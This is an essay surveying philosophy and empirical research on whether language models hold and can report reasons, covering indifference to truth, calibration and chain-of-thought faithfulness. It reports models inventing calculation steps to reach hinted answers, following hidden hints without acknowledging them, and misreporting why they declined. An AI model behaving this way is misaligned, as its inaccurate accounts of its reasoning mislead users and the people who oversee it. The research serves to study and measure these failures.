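The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to justify the belief about tigers. Someone who can't recall where they learned it might reason that they feel sure, and that such feelings have proved reliable in the past. A model could reason the same way about its confidence, but only if that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones and the model had a record of how reliably it had done so.

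#### The space of reasons

Another tradition explains reasons by what people do with their claims. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say and can be asked to do so. Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), arguing that people who assert a claim commit themselves to defending it if challenged and to accepting what follows from it. Others keep track of these commitments and of whether the speaker is entitled to them.

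Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". A language model resembles the parrot much less than a simple detector does, because the model can draw these inferences, offer reasons and withdraw a claim.

It is less clear that anyone can hold a model to its commitments. In an exchange from *The Polite Liar*, a user asks a model for the time in Tokyo. The model answers 3:47 PM, then apologises and retracts the answer when the user points out that it has no real-time access. Within the conversation, this looks like a speaker losing its entitlement to a claim. But the exchange does not by itself change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake in a new conversation. A developer or a user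 who repeats the claim can be held responsible in a more lasting way.

A more radical objection is that models cannot state reasons at all, because their outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker means. If a model has no such intentions, its sentence has neither meaning.

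One response is that words get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and a model might reproduce those relations without having intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. So on their view, a reader could get a reason from an explanation that meant nothing when the model produced it.

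### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to whether a claim is true. Liars, by contrast, have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. As an example of bullshit, Fisher (2024) describes a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the idea to ChatGPT. As Fisher explains, they argue that it produces "soft bullshit", which does not require the speaker to intend to mislead people about what it is doing. They count a speaker as indifferent if it has no attitude towards the truth of what it says, so any system without attitudes is indifferent in this sense.

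Fisher objects that a system with no mental states may not be a speaker. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone, and they aren't bullshitting either. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't depend on attitudes, under which a model bullshits if it answers a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. Fisher argues that models can do this, but that suitable safeguards could stop them.

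Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 it described the accident in detail, including Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. The two responses illustrate the kind of evidence that is relevant under Fisher's definition, but they can't show that ChatGPT had begun to check its claims, since chance or a general increase in caution could also explain the change.

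The argument about bullshit thus depends on what indifference means. If it means having no attitude toward the truth, a pocket calculator is also indifferent, and better answers could not change that. If it means that the output doesn't depend on any assessment of the claim, a model that reliably answers when it has evidence and abstains when it doesn't is not clearly indifferent. The steering experiments on Gemma are relevant to this second meaning because they suggest that an internal signal related to confidence affects whether the model answers.

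The same model may assess one claim but not another. Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64 when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. They compare this to bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. If the prompt hinted at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it.

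#### Blaming the training

*The Polite Liar*, by Bentley DeVilling, argues that models are indifferent to truth because they are trained on human ratings, where the reward does not depend directly on whether an answer is true. The argument is conceptual and presents no new data. It also applies only to some kinds of training. RLCR, for example, bases its reward on whether the answer is correct.

DeVilling's distinction between calibration and humility has wider force. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, the user can't tell that nearly a third are wrong. DeVilling proposes to compare how strongly a model asserts a claim with how well the evidence supports it:

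Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from the evidence

A value near 1 would mean that the two match, and a much higher value would mean that the model was overstating its case. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory way to measure the support. Abstention helps with overstatement only for answers below the confidence threshold. Above it, a model could still use the same tone for an answer with 75% confidence and one with 99%.

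#### Explanations as learned patterns

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's explanations resemble reasoning because its training text is full of human reasoning. They focus on inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who finds a laptop missing and footprints by the window may consider a burglary and a friend's visit, then choose whichever better fits all the facts. Floridi and colleagues accept that models produce plausible explanations, but deny that models test these against reality without help from other systems.

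Their account explains why a sound explanation is weak evidence that the model used the reasoning in it. But a model can use intermediate steps, as the experiment with Dallas shows. It takes an experiment to tell whether a particular explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

Many reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

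#### Hints that models leave out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model saw every question without a hint and with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included appeals to sycophancy, answers placed in metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. They influenced the answer in 10,276 of the runs with a hint, or about 29%.

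Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Across models, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and sycophancy (53.9%). Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are summaries that leave many things out. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will often not learn that a hint affected it.

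The exact rates depend on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

#### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested this idea on three small models with three kinds of hints: a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, an answer in metadata, and black squares that marked an option. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint.

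The researchers then replaced these chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting, 60% of the time. The text had therefore contributed to some answers even though it never mentioned the hint. A separate analysis found that part of a hint's influence could pass through a chain of thought that did not mention it.

They also sampled 128 responses to each question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. If *n* responses follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is:

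faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B's average was close to 90% with 16 responses, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra responses made little difference for the metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness about the professor is incompleteness.

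The study's measure is generous, however. If 10 of 100 responses mentioned the hint, faithful@16 would be 84%, but someone who read a single response would see the hint mentioned only 10% of the time. The study shows that omitting a hint does not prove that the whole explanation is false. This is less reassuring for a user who wants to know the main reason for one answer. An explanation that gives three accurate points about biology but omits the professor's opinion leaves out what the user most needs to assess.

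#### Reasons for choices

Hints test whether a model admits to an influence researchers added. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) instead compared the reasons models gave with reasons inferred from their choices. The models had to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. With each choice, the model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

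For each model and theme, the researchers used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave to each attribute:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ · *d*ᵢ

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d*ᵢ is how many levels better A is on attribute *i*, and βᵢ is the weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability but one level worse on safety, the sum is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the model should choose A about 73% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If the model's stated reason is durability, it does not match the main factor in the choice.

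The researchers tested eight versions of four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, on 100 new problems per theme. The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model to score each attribute in a separate conversation gave almost the same result, 61.3%. Turning on reasoning improved the match in every theme for three of the four models, but the match fell for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model.

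The stated reason differed from the inferred one 42.0% of the time when the two strongest attributes had similar effects, compared with 11.0% when one attribute was clearly the strongest. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated reason differed from the inferred driver and, to compare their influence, removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes are noise, since two runs of the same problem with different random sampling or order of presentation gave the same choice only 73% of the time. But noise should affect both figures, so it does not obviously explain the gap. The stated reason often influenced the choice without being the main influence.

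Freedman and Toni describe the models as having "superficial beliefs", meaning that they behave as if they had priorities but can only partly report them. The problems had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well models report their reasons for factual claims. The method could also be used on factual questions, because researchers can remove a piece of evidence from a question and see whether the answer changes.

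### Sources and context as reasons

A model that works from a document can often meet a stricter standard than one that answers from memory. The document may give a good reason to believe the answer, and the model can quote the relevant line for the user to check. Researchers can test whether the answer is based on the document by removing or changing that line, as Şenol and colleagues did with their paired documents.

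A citation alone does not show that a model had a reason for its answer. The model might recall an answer from its training and then search for a page that agrees with it. The page would be a good reason to accept the answer, but it would not be the model's basis for it. The cited source may also fail to support the claim. Fan and colleagues found that this happened often, even when models could search the web.

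The same reasoning applies to steps that a model writes down. If changing an intermediate result in a calculation changes the final answer, the answer depends on that step, and the user can inspect the step. If no change to the steps changes the answer, the steps are at most a separate argument for it.

### What good abstention would show

If a model gives the birthdays of thousands of well-documented people but declines to give birthdays it has never encountered, its answers must depend on something that differs between the two groups of people. A stored memory of each date would be a good reason for answering, while familiarity with the name alone would be a much weaker one.

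Even perfect abstention would not show that a model can state its actual reasons. A model could correctly answer every sum it attempted, decline every sum that was too hard for it, and still describe a method it never used. If separate software decides which answers to release, the system's responses depend on the evidence, but the model may have no information about why some of its answers are withheld.

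A model that abstains poorly may still have reasons for some of its answers. A student who guesses at half the questions in an exam may have excellent reasons for the other half. The guesses make it harder for an examiner to tell which answers have reasons behind them, and asking the student to explain each one helps only if the explanations are honest and accurate.

A decision to abstain can also have a reason, and a model may misreport it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin, it had not searched any records. It declined because the name was unfamiliar, which left its default refusal in place. Researchers could test such reports by asking a model why it declined, supplying whatever it said was missing, and checking whether it then answers.
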